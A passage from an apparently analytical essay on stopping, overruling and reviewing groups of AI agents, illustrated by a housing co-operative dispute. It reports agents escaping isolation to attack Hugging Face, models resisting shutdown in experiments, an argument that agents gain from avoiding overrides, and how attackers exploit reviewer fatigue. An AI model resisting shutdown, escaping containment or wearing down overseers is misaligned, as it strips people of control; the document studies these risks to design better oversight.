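The three could still have lost at almost every step. If detection, classification, the freeze and the ruling each work 90% of the time, independently of one another, all four work only about 66% of the time. The arbitrator could also have read "sale" literally. That ruling would have passed every audit, because the logged steps would have matched the written rules. If the freeze had ended with her ruling, the three might have won their appeal too late to get the room back.

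Even if the three win, the five can come back with a nine-year lease, then with a series of one-year leases, and the three have to object each time. The co-operative could require a new reason for reopening a settled question, but the arbitrator would have to judge what counts as new. Every ruling also depends on the agents having followed the software's instruction to stop.

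## Stopping and overruling a group of agents

Suppose the arbitrator has blocked the lease of the common room, but the co-operative's orchestrator began assigning work before the dispute started. One agent hired a surveyor, another booked a removal firm for the prayer mats, and a third asked a letting agency to find the members a new place to meet. One of the removal firm's own agents has hired a van from another company, and the van will still arrive on Thursday despite the arbitrator's decision.

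Someone can stop a single agent by cutting its access to its tools, and can read one log to see what it has done. A group is harder to stop because agents pass work to one another. If each agent hands tasks to three more, three rounds of delegation produce 40 agents (1 + 3 + 9 + 27), and halting the orchestrator stops only one of them. Some of the other 39 may be run by organisations that have no duty to obey an order to stop. Stopping the agents also leaves their bookings, messages and payments in place.

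### Places to intervene

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous technology, identifies at least six places where someone can halt a running agent system. It lists the model, which only produces text, separately from the program around it, which holds the passwords and sends the emails.

| Place | What a halt does there | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
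|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Stops new output | Instructions it has already issued | The model's provider |
| Connections to tools | Cuts the program off from a service | Work through other services | The organisation using the agent |
| Program's server | Shuts the program down | The program, if someone restarts it elsewhere | That organisation or a cloud company |
| Model's servers | Stop the model answering requests | The program and any tool requests in progress | The model's provider |
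| Processors | Withholds computing hardware | Chips already in use, since export controls cover only their purchase | Chip maker or regulator |
| Power supply | Turns the equipment off | Effects on other systems, while the logs may be damaged | Utility or data centre |

Of the halts in the table, the members can probably use only the second and third. Cutting the connections is usually the better first step. The program is ordinary software, so closing its payment account stops further payments whatever the model writes. None of the halts cancels the van, so someone has to contact the hire company to do that.

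In July 2026, during an internal security test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate. They reached the open internet, and 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, cites the incident as one of two developments that showed the growing risks.

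Perez argues that people could also intervene in the agents' shared channel, and found no law or standard that covers such channels. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, so halting them one at a time would have left the halted agents' messages available to the rest. The co-operative has the same problem on a small scale, since a restarted agent may book the removal firm again if a shared note still reads "room leased from March". Whoever stops the group should therefore block new messages, keep the old ones as evidence and correct the notes before any agent reads them.

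### From the order to the restart

Before carrying out an override, the software has to check who is giving the order and whether that person is authorized to give it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights on the orders of a stranger posing as its owner. A separate program should make this check, so that the agent never decides whether a valid order applies to it.

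The order also needs a trigger. A single forbidden act, such as signing the lease, is easy to define, but a series of small steps is harder to notice. In a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori that Perez cites, a monitor detected about 95% of violations by drifting agents, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. In a group, each agent may take only one of the steps. Hiring a surveyor, booking a removal firm and asking about other rooms are each harmless alone. Only someone who sees all three can tell that the co-operative is losing its common room, so it should monitor the group's combined actions as well as each agent's.

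Next, someone has to trace the delegated work. Each task could carry a number that stays with it through every handover, along with the name of the person who approved it. A search for the lease's number would find the removal firm and, if the firm kept the number, the van. If agents record each handover correctly 95% of the time, the record of a chain of four handovers is complete in only 81% of cases. The software should therefore ask every agent on the trail to confirm that it has stopped, and assume that any agent that doesn't reply is still running. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report that grew out of an international meeting on AI safety, includes traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing AI agents. Interruptibility is another, listed separately from human oversight.

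An abrupt halt can do damage. Perez compares agents to a chemical plant, where cutting the power mid-reaction may cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent. If the agents stop while the removal firm is at work, the prayer mats may be left on the pavement. A sensible order would be to block new delegation and irreversible actions first, then finish or cancel short tasks, then shut down the programs. Cutting the power should come last because it can destroy logs that people need for the later steps.

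A safe halt also has to suspend votes. If a supplier withdraws the model that the three prayer agents run on while the other five agents keep running, the next vote on Fridays will be five to nil. The co-operative could pause voting until all eight agents are back or let the three members cast their own votes.

Undoing the actions works best in reverse order, starting at the end of the chain. If the co-operative cancels the removal firm first, the firm's agent may close the job without cancelling the van. The trace lists what to undo, and the members can sort the list into actions they can cancel for free, actions they can cancel for a fee and actions they can only apologise for. For example, the surveyor may charge a fee, and the letting agency will still know that the members were thinking of moving.

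The last step is deciding when the agents may resume. The laws that Perez surveyed barely cover this step, so companies have had to improvise. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, citing a way of bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, trained a filter that blocked the bypass, and restored access in stages by 1 July. OpenAI paused staff access to a long-running model after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. The company used those failures to build new tests and monitoring before it restored limited access, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

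By September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* was calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, meaning evidence-based arguments about risk, but OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration. It is reasonable to ask for evidence that someone has fixed the cause of a halt. It would be better for someone other than the operator to judge it, since the operator usually wants the system running again.

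### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff, and release to the public. Models are trained without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

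A central system tracks the models' research jobs and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to step in, as OpenAI's *Control Room* describes. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
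3. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store that the software uses when it checks permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software "fails closed", meaning it refuses every request until the service returns.

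This design doesn't depend on the model's co-operation, and the refusal applies to every agent in a job at once. But eight agents that each act every five seconds could take 56 more actions in those 35 seconds. Control Room also works at the model's end of the table above, so it cannot recall a request that another company's system has already accepted.

OpenAI can build such a system because it runs the models, the servers and the jobs itself. Control Room covers all its frontier research jobs, and its public services have separate arrangements for taking models offline. The co-operative could copy the rule that agents must keep renewing their permission to act, but could not impose it on the removal firm.

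### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez tried to measure this using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop the method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system and, if nothing did, whether anything could have. Nothing stopped the system in 972 (80%) of the 1,213 incidents where AI was central.

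Perez defines a stop strictly. In 2016 a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete.

Institutions stopped the systems in most of the 241 cases. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government bodies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut systems off in 34. Built-in technical stops, the closest thing to a kill switch, worked in 32.

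The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Corrected for chance, the agreement scores are 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect. Perez settled the disagreements through personal review and fixed rules, the last of which counted against the study's thesis. Settling the contested cases the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86%. Perez also checked 24 of the harder cases where the models had agreed and changed five, which shows that both models can make the same mistake.

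A larger problem is that the database collects things that went wrong. If someone halts an agent before it does harm, there is usually nothing to report. The 80% is therefore the share of reported harms that nobody interrupted, which could be much higher than the share of dangerous situations in which people fail to act.

The study also contains little about groups of software agents. Only 120 of the incidents involved systems that acted autonomously over several steps, and many of these were vehicles or robots. Someone stopped 32% of these autonomous systems, compared with 18% of systems that only produced an output. Perez judged that most incidents where a stop was possible but missing lacked legal authority, partly because a rule put deepfakes and similar material in that category. Among autonomous systems, however, 30 cases lacked the technology and five lacked the authority. Only six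 of those 30 involved software agents, too few to support a firm conclusion about systems like the co-operative's.

### Duties to build and use a stop

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company frameworks for AI, and found binding requirements to stop a system or service in seven: the EU's AI Act, a Californian law on labelling AI content, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws and a Vietnamese one. That proportion slightly understates the law's coverage, because thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots and nine are technical standards or company commitments, most of them not binding. Still, only the EU, Vietnamese and one of the South Korean laws provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The others provide for measures such as suspending a service or cancelling a licence.

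Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can halt it safely with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must suspend it if there is reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed. Neither duty applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

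The Act leaves out most of the steps needed to stop a group of agents. It does not define a safe state, and it does not let any public authority use the stop button. Companies must inform one another and the authorities about serious incidents, with deadlines of two to fifteen days, but nobody has to confirm that every part of the system has stopped. The duty can also fall on the wrong company, because a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system legally becomes its provider, even if another firm still runs the underlying model.

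The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 but not passed, would require large developers to be able to stop a model's output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, or shut the model down. The government could order any of these measures after a defined incident, and developers would have to preserve the model and its records. The bill does not specify the sequence of these measures, so a company could comply with an order to shut down a model while the surrounding program continued with requests already sent.

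### Whether almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid an override

An agent may have a reason to avoid an override even if its goal is harmless. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that this is true of almost any goal that an agent treats as settled. A settled goal is one that the agent does not expect an override to improve, either by correcting the goal or by correcting its own mistakes in pursuing it. People who can override the agent may end its work at any time, so their power lowers how much of the goal it can expect to achieve. In simplified form, if q is the chance of an override and L is the share of the goal that would be lost, the override costs

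q × L.

If q is 10% and L is 80%, the loss is 8% of the goal, whether the goal is selling the room or making the members happy.

An agent with the second goal has no reason to harm the members, but it could still gain if they used the override less. Clark asks when such an agent would have nothing to gain from influencing the people who hold the override. If its influence makes them worse off, that sets back the agent's goal, but only in proportion to their number. On the assumptions most favourable to deterrence, the agent has nothing to gain only if the holders' share of the population is at least as large as the share of its goal that it would recover by influencing them.

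If one of the eight members holds the override, her share is 12.5%, which exceeds 8%, so the agent gains nothing. If five people hold the override for a system that serves 10,000, their share is 0.05%, and the deterrent almost disappears. Even the first result assumes that the influence would make the member lose all her welfare. If she lost only a tenth of it, the deterrent would shrink to 1.25%, which is less than 8% and therefore too small.

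The argument is sound for settled goals, but agents do not have to treat their goals as settled. Suppose an agent puts the chance that the members want a sale at p. A sale they want is worth 1, and a sale they do not want is worth −1. The agent can sell at once or leave the choice to a person who chooses wrongly with probability e. Selling at once is worth p − (1 − p) on average, and leaving the choice to the person is worth p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e. The override therefore adds

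(1 − p) − e.

By the agent's own estimate, an override helps whenever the person is less likely to be wrong than the agent. If the agent is 60% sure and the person errs 10% of the time, the override adds 0.3 to the expected value. If the agent is 95% sure, the same override subtracts 0.05. An overconfident agent can therefore judge a useful override to be harmful. Clark accepts that agents uncertain of their goals would prefer to defer, provided that their uncertainty is accurate and the people are reasonably rational. The argument also excludes agents that do not rank every pair of outcomes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed building agents this way so that they accept shutdown.

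Clark also concedes that the argument gives the direction of an incentive but not its strength. An agent has no reason to act on an 8% loss if every way of avoiding it would lose it more. Experiments suggest the strength varies widely. Perez reviews work by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with a shutdown to finish a task in up to 97% of runs, even when told to allow the shutdown. Chen and colleagues tested more realistic and harmless scenarios and found resistance to shutdown at a rate of about 16%, among the lowest of the problems they measured. Perez found only two cases of a system resisting a stop among the 1,213 incidents, although the database contains few autonomous systems and most of its incidents predate the current models.

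These results give good reason to plan for resistance, but they do not show that agents normally resist. Telling agents to accept a stop is a poor plan. When Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), most models became more likely to resist. It is safer to put the stop control in separate software that the agent cannot change. The agent's incentive to resist then matters much less, though the agent could still try to influence the people in charge of that software.

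### Who should hold the override

A single operator can stop agents quickly and in the right order. But if the co-operative's only operator is away or belongs to the events group, the prayer group has no protection. A central stop can also be too broad. In June 2026, an order about foreign nationals cut off all of Anthropic's users because the company could not sort them by nationality.

Each principal should at least be able to stop her own agent without anyone's consent, since she is most likely to notice that it is misrepresenting her. This power is not enough on its own, because it would not stop work that the other seven agents had arranged, and her side could lose a vote if she withdrew her agent.

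The co-operative could instead give all eight members the power to stop the whole group. Clark's argument offers some support for this, because an agent that wanted to prevent a stop would have to influence more people. As with votes on the sale, the number of members needed to block a stop depends on the threshold. It takes all eight if any one member can stop the group alone, six if three must agree, and one if the decision must be unanimous.

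Letting more members stop the agents also leads to more mistaken stops. If each member has an independent 1% chance of stopping the agents needlessly in a given week, one member will do so about once every two years, while eight members will cause a needless stop in about four weeks of every year. Giving everyone a button also doesn't ensure that somebody will press it. In February 2026, people walked past a man trapped in an escalator near Boston for more than twenty minutes without using the stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, according to Perez. Similarly, the co-operative should hold occasional drills, although practice won't help members who receive more alerts than they can read.

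When agents belong to several organisations, nobody may have the authority to stop them all. After the Conficker computer worm began spreading in November 2008, security companies, internet registries and service providers formed a group to contain it, but the group couldn't force any of its members to act. Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude that no single party can ensure the safety of AI agents, because responsibility is spread across developers, users, cloud companies and open-source projects. The co-operative's contract with the removal firm should therefore require the firm to pass any stop order on to its suppliers and confirm that they have obeyed it.

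Railways and refineries split the power to stop operations, and the co-operative could copy them. A train passenger can raise the alarm, but the driver and the control room decide how to stop safely. In California, any refinery employee can recommend a shutdown for safety reasons, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one. In the co-operative, any member could order a one-day pause in shared work that is hard to undo. The operator would have to carry out the pause at once, stopping tasks in a safe order. Extending the pause would take three members.

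Overruling the agents should be harder than pausing them, because it replaces their decision. If the chair could both pause and overrule them, she could cancel the prayer group's Friday and give the evening to a film. Replacing a decision should require at least as many votes as making it did, and should not take away a turn that a group has already won. Even a pause made in good faith may leave the room locked on the prayer group's Friday. The ledger should record that evening as lost, so that the group keeps its claim to the next one.

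## Whether people can keep up

A member who can stop the agents still has to notice in time that something is wrong. Eight agents can agree on a schedule and book a surveyor while she makes a cup of tea, and they keep working after she goes to bed. The case against vetoes, waiting periods and stop buttons starts from the fact that agents act faster than people can review. An organisation that insists on review has to slow its agents down, so it loses customers to a rival that skips review and finishes first. The careful organisation then either fails or keeps its review only on paper, which leaves people with a right to intervene that they can't use in time.

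Some companies already reason this way. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

The objection combines three problems. Actions are delayed while they wait for approval. Members can read only so many requests carefully in a day, even when nothing is urgent. They also lose skill, though more slowly, so a treasurer who has spent two years approving an agent's accounts may no longer recognise a bad set. Solving one problem can leave the others in place. For example, a longer cooling-off period gives a member more time to object, but it doesn't help her read 200 requests carefully.

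### How much one reviewer can take

Reid and colleagues use the term oversight saturation for what happens when agents produce more activity than people can examine. Reviewers begin to trust the agents' output without forming their own view, or they answer so many requests that approving becomes a reflex. This can start long before a harmful action gets through and go unnoticed, because reviewers keep approving requests as usual.

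Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a model of this. A software filter gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a person. The chance that she stops a dangerous action is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C)),

where load is the number of reviews she has done and C is the number she can do before she tires. If C is 25, she makes no mistakes in her first 25 reviews. Her reliability falls to 0.6 at the 45th review and reaches its floor of 0.2 at the 65th.

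Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of them risky enough to need approval or an outright block.

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is a simulation, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people. The reviewer in the model is perfect when fresh and never recovers once tired, neither of which is realistic. Turan also chose mostly hard cases, so the high percentages are weak evidence about ordinary work.

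The result also depends on the filter choosing actions better than chance would. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five, so extra reviews do harm only when safe actions use up her attention before the dangerous ones arrive. Suppose the dangerous actions are spread evenly and the filter picks 80 of the 125 actions for review at random. With C at 25, she would catch about two-fifths of the dangerous ones, compared with nearly half if she reviewed everything.

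An attacker can exploit the same fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a filter sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, the malicious one has a 40% chance of approval after 50 harmless ones. When the filter sends 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the attack has any chance. For example, someone who wanted to sell the common room could have the agents ask members about light bulbs all week before asking them to approve the sale contract.

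Reid and colleagues would set a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. This protects reviewers' attention but increases waiting, and those who raise the speed objection argue that nobody can accept that trade-off.

### What happens to real reviewers

The best field evidence comes from programmers who review code written by agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 of them through 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. The typical time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably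 because of a longer queue rather than slower reading.

The reviewers may have learned to trust good work. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality, so they cannot rule this out. They lean towards habituation because the people whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on. Approval of the agents' code rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. This is evidence against the agents having improved, though reviewers may still have been discovering how good the agents already were. Reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general, since approval of code written by people fell in the same projects.

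*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the trusting explanation some support. The study tracked 802 developers at a company whose management wanted to double output with AI. Proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. People commented on 21% of changes, down from 39%. Yet the share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise.

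On this evidence, the lighter review did no obvious damage. But counting reversals is a crude measure, because it misses faults nobody has found yet. It would also miss most harms to a minority, because few people in the majority ask to reverse a change that suits them.

Human review seems least common where one person runs many agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI research projects, a second person reviewed about 80% of changes made without AI, but fewer than 30% of changes from people who run fleets of agents. Part of this gap predates the agents, since that group's review rate was only about 50% in early 2024.

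Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a test that, unlike the studies above, could show which approvals were mistakes. During sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the test replaced one permission request on screen with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers caught it in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

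Even the fresh testers were far worse than the reviewer in Turan's model. These results call for caution because Anthropic sells the AI reviewer it compared with people, and paid testers may care less about a command than someone with real files to lose. People who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth request more often, which would exaggerate the decline. Still, the 13.6% figure would need a very large correction before it described a working safeguard.

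Many users turn off approval requests altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and mentions a setting that turns off every request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. The collection contains only incidents and security flaws, so it cannot show how often turning off approvals leads to trouble.

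People who switch off approval prompts may still watch what their agents do. According to a summary of Anthropic's usage data on jc-aiwiki, the share of Claude Code sessions with automatic approval rises from 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced. The rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may be moving from approving every step to watching and intervening when needed. That could work well for one person at a desk with one agent, but not for eight members whose agents negotiate overnight.

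### Competition from rivals who skip review

Findings from the company that He and colleagues studied support part of the speed objection. Changes written with AI took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to completion than comparable changes by the same people. The company kept up by routing work around human reviewers rather than by speeding up their reviews.

Competition can make this hard to resist. Reid and colleagues describe adaptation pressures, under which repeated dealings favour the strategies that beat the others, whatever the principals intended. A careless firm's mistakes may eventually hurt it, but only if the firm bears the losses. Suppose a company manages rooms for hundreds of co-operatives, and its agents ignore what three out of every eight members want. The other five are content and the service is cheap and fast, so the company loses little business.

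A firm that protects minorities when its competitors don't may therefore lose to them. This is a strong argument for rules that bind every competitor, rather than for having no rules, because a wait that all of them must observe puts none of them at a disadvantage.

The pressure is also weaker than it sounds for many decisions. The co-operative isn't racing a competitor when it decides how to use its Friday evenings. A sale takes months anyway, and most serious buyers will wait another week. When seconds do matter, as in defending a computer network from an attack, the members would do better to set limits beforehand than to expect anyone to approve each step.

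### Asking only about what cannot be undone

People could review only the actions that can't be reversed. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so the agent can work without asking. By default, the user has to approve only access outside the project, such as reading a secret key, which can't be undone.

On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 requests per task with this system and 0.9 without it, and it succeeded about equally often. In another 11 tasks, an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as deleting source files. The agent detected and undid the damage in eight of these tasks. In the other three, it treated the damage as part of the task, but the original files were safe until the user's final check.

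The new system does reduce requests, although OpenAI's Codex, a competing agent, also needed only 0.4 per task without it. The method requires software that can hold an action back, which works for files but not for emails or a surveyor's visit. The user also still has to review the changes at the end, and a tired user can approve fifty at once without checking them as easily as one.

In the co-operative, showing people only irreversible decisions would be too narrow, because the prayer group lost its Fridays through a series of reversible ones. People should therefore also see decisions on which the blind first votes differed. If the agents make 200 decisions a day and the members see only the sale, a dispute over a Friday and a large payment, they can probably give each of the three proper thought.

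### Rules that only postpone the decision

Another reply is that people should set rules in advance and let software apply them at any speed. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

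One group approved every action. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Design | People | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
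| AI model reviews first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The people with their own rules had the weakest protection, although they felt as much in control as the others. The difference between them and the people who approved every action was statistically significant, but the difference between them and the people with the AI model was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

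This is mostly because of the rules people chose. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which sent the decision back to the user. When asked, users who had set rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action one by one. They may have been less careful because they had already set a rule, but they also saw a different selection of actions, so the cause is unclear.

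Vague categories explain only some of the reluctance to commit. A ban on spending would also have blocked the ride to the airport. But a "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions and nothing useful, and only 10 of the 35 users chose it. They did not know what it would block when they wrote their rules, and nothing real was at stake in a session of about 11 minutes.

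Setting policy in advance therefore saves attention only if the rule determines at least part of the outcome. "No sale without seven votes" blocks a sale even if all eight members are asleep, while "Ask the members before selling the room" leaves the whole decision to whoever is awake that night.

### Rotation, rest and practice

If reviewers tire, an organisation can use more of them. In Turan's model with C at 25, five people who each review 25 of the 125 actions never tire, and reviewing everything becomes the best policy. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and rechecking any reviewer's long run of approvals, but their study tested neither measure.

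Rotating reviewers doesn't reduce the total work, and eight neighbours with jobs have little time for it. Rotation may also do little to improve the reviews. If Anthropic's figures are roughly right, replacing every tired reviewer with a fresh one would raise the share of dangerous commands caught from 5% to only 17%.

A fresh reviewer may not know the work either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise automated work stop doing it themselves, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

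The paper's proposed remedies include breaks, shifts, regular practice without AI, and training in the errors that agents typically make. Reviewers would record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Managers would plant known errors in the agents' work, and a reviewer who missed them would get a rest, a different task or more training. The paper bases these proposals on earlier research and does not test them.

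Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise one step of a plan that is already under way. This difference is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people can't learn.

Practice takes little enough effort for the co-operative to try it anyway. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for people, partly to maintain their skills. The members could draw up one month's schedule by hand each year. Anyone who had to fit prayer times into a blank calendar would quickly notice if the agents had stopped making room for them.

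### When an AI system does the reviewing

A delegate could speak for a member who is asleep or away, as simulated delegates did when they voted on behalf of absent members under turn-taking rules. Its value depends on what it learned from. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A delegate trained on a tired member's approvals would learn to approve everything. The co-operative should train it on decisions the member made with time to think.

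AI systems are also taking over the review. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code now normally starts in a mode where a second model reviews actions "instead of you". Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar option in Codex. In Anthropic's test, this second model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so together they would have caught 943. Requiring a person to approve every command of this kind is hard to defend.

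The commands in that test were clearly dangerous, however, and disputes over values are rarely so clear-cut. A blocking rate can also leave out whether users wanted the action. In Yan's experiment, one of the seven unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The AI model referred all seven to the users, and 37 of 44 approved the call. Yan counts this as a failure to block overreach, but many of those users may have been glad of the call. A reviewer that blocked all seven actions would have scored 100% while taking the choice away from users who wanted to make it.

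Choosing the reviewer is also a decision about values. Turan had a language model play three different characters and judge the 125 actions as each one. The cautious character called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe, so choosing between them determines whether dozens of actions ever reach a person.

Members can hand the review to an AI and still keep their agency if they choose what it looks for, can inspect what it let through, and have the time and power to change the result. A member whose name appears under approvals she had no real chance to refuse has agency only in form. An AI reviewer that checks the co-operative's schedule for danger would pass 52 weeks of film nights without comment. It could help the three only if it were instructed to look for people who keep losing and required to take such cases to the members.

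## Capture of the rules and of those who apply them

Capture means that a party gains control of a rule that should restrain it, or of the people or software that apply the rule. An AI reviewer that looks for people who keep losing protects the prayer group only until somebody edits its instructions. The events group has captured the reviewer if it can edit those instructions. Capture doesn't require breaking any rule. The five members who want events could get their way by choosing how the software counts votes, what the members vote on, who has a vote and what the overseer reads.

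### Choosing how to count

The members earlier rated events and prayer on a scale from 0 to 10. A third option could be a shared evening with prayer at sunset and a film at eight.

| Option | Rating from each of the five | Rating from each of the three | First choices | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 6 | 1 | 5 | 33 | 1 |
| Prayer | 2 | 9 | 3 | 37 | 2 |
| Shared evening | 4 | 4 | 0 | 32 | 4 |

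Events win if the orchestrator counts first choices, prayer wins if it adds up the ratings, and the shared evening wins if it picks the option with the highest minimum rating. The members' wishes are the same in all three cases. Each rule is respectable, so someone who chose one for its result could easily defend it on principle.

People often leave this choice to the software without noticing. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested how three language models make it, using 2,000 sets of ratings in which two people had each rated five options. Half the sets were random numbers and half came from real film ratings. In 1,200 of the sets, the option with the highest total differed from the one with the highest minimum. In one of these, the first person rated the options 0, 4, 1, 4 and 2, and the second 4, 2, 9, 4 and 2. The third option has the highest total, 10,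 but the first person gave it only a 1. The fourth has the highest minimum, with a 4 from each person and a total of 8.

Each model received every set under three conditions. In the first, the request did not mention who should choose the rule. In the second, it told the model to consult the users and leave the choice to them. In the third, it authorised the model to choose. The table covers the 1,200 sets on which the two rules disagreed.

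| Model | Picked an option, rule not mentioned | Picked an option, users keep the choice | Picked an option, model has the choice | Chose the highest total when it had the choice (random / film ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 0.08% | 100% | 79.2% / 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.9% | 0% | 100% | 52.8% / 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.1% | 0% | 100% | 81.0% / 86.0% |

When users kept the choice, the models almost always explained which approach led to which option and asked which approach to use. When both people had the same favourite, the models still recommended it in 83% to 100% of cases, so they had not simply become reluctant to answer. All three models applied both rules perfectly when told which to use, so arithmetic errors don't explain the differences in the last column.

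The models were also inconsistent. Repeating an identical prompt changed the selected option in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. A chair who dislikes the first answer could therefore ask again and sometimes get one they prefer.

Du studied only pairs of people with explicit ratings, and nobody in the experiment was trying to manipulate the result. Still, telling a model to leave the choice of rule to its users takes almost no effort and worked nearly every time. However, the model's question goes to whoever is typing. In Du's example the two people are "You" and "Other", so one of them gets to choose the rule for both. In the co-operative, that person would probably be the chair. The members should agree on the rule before anyone submits ratings, and forbid repeat runs.

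### Setting the agenda

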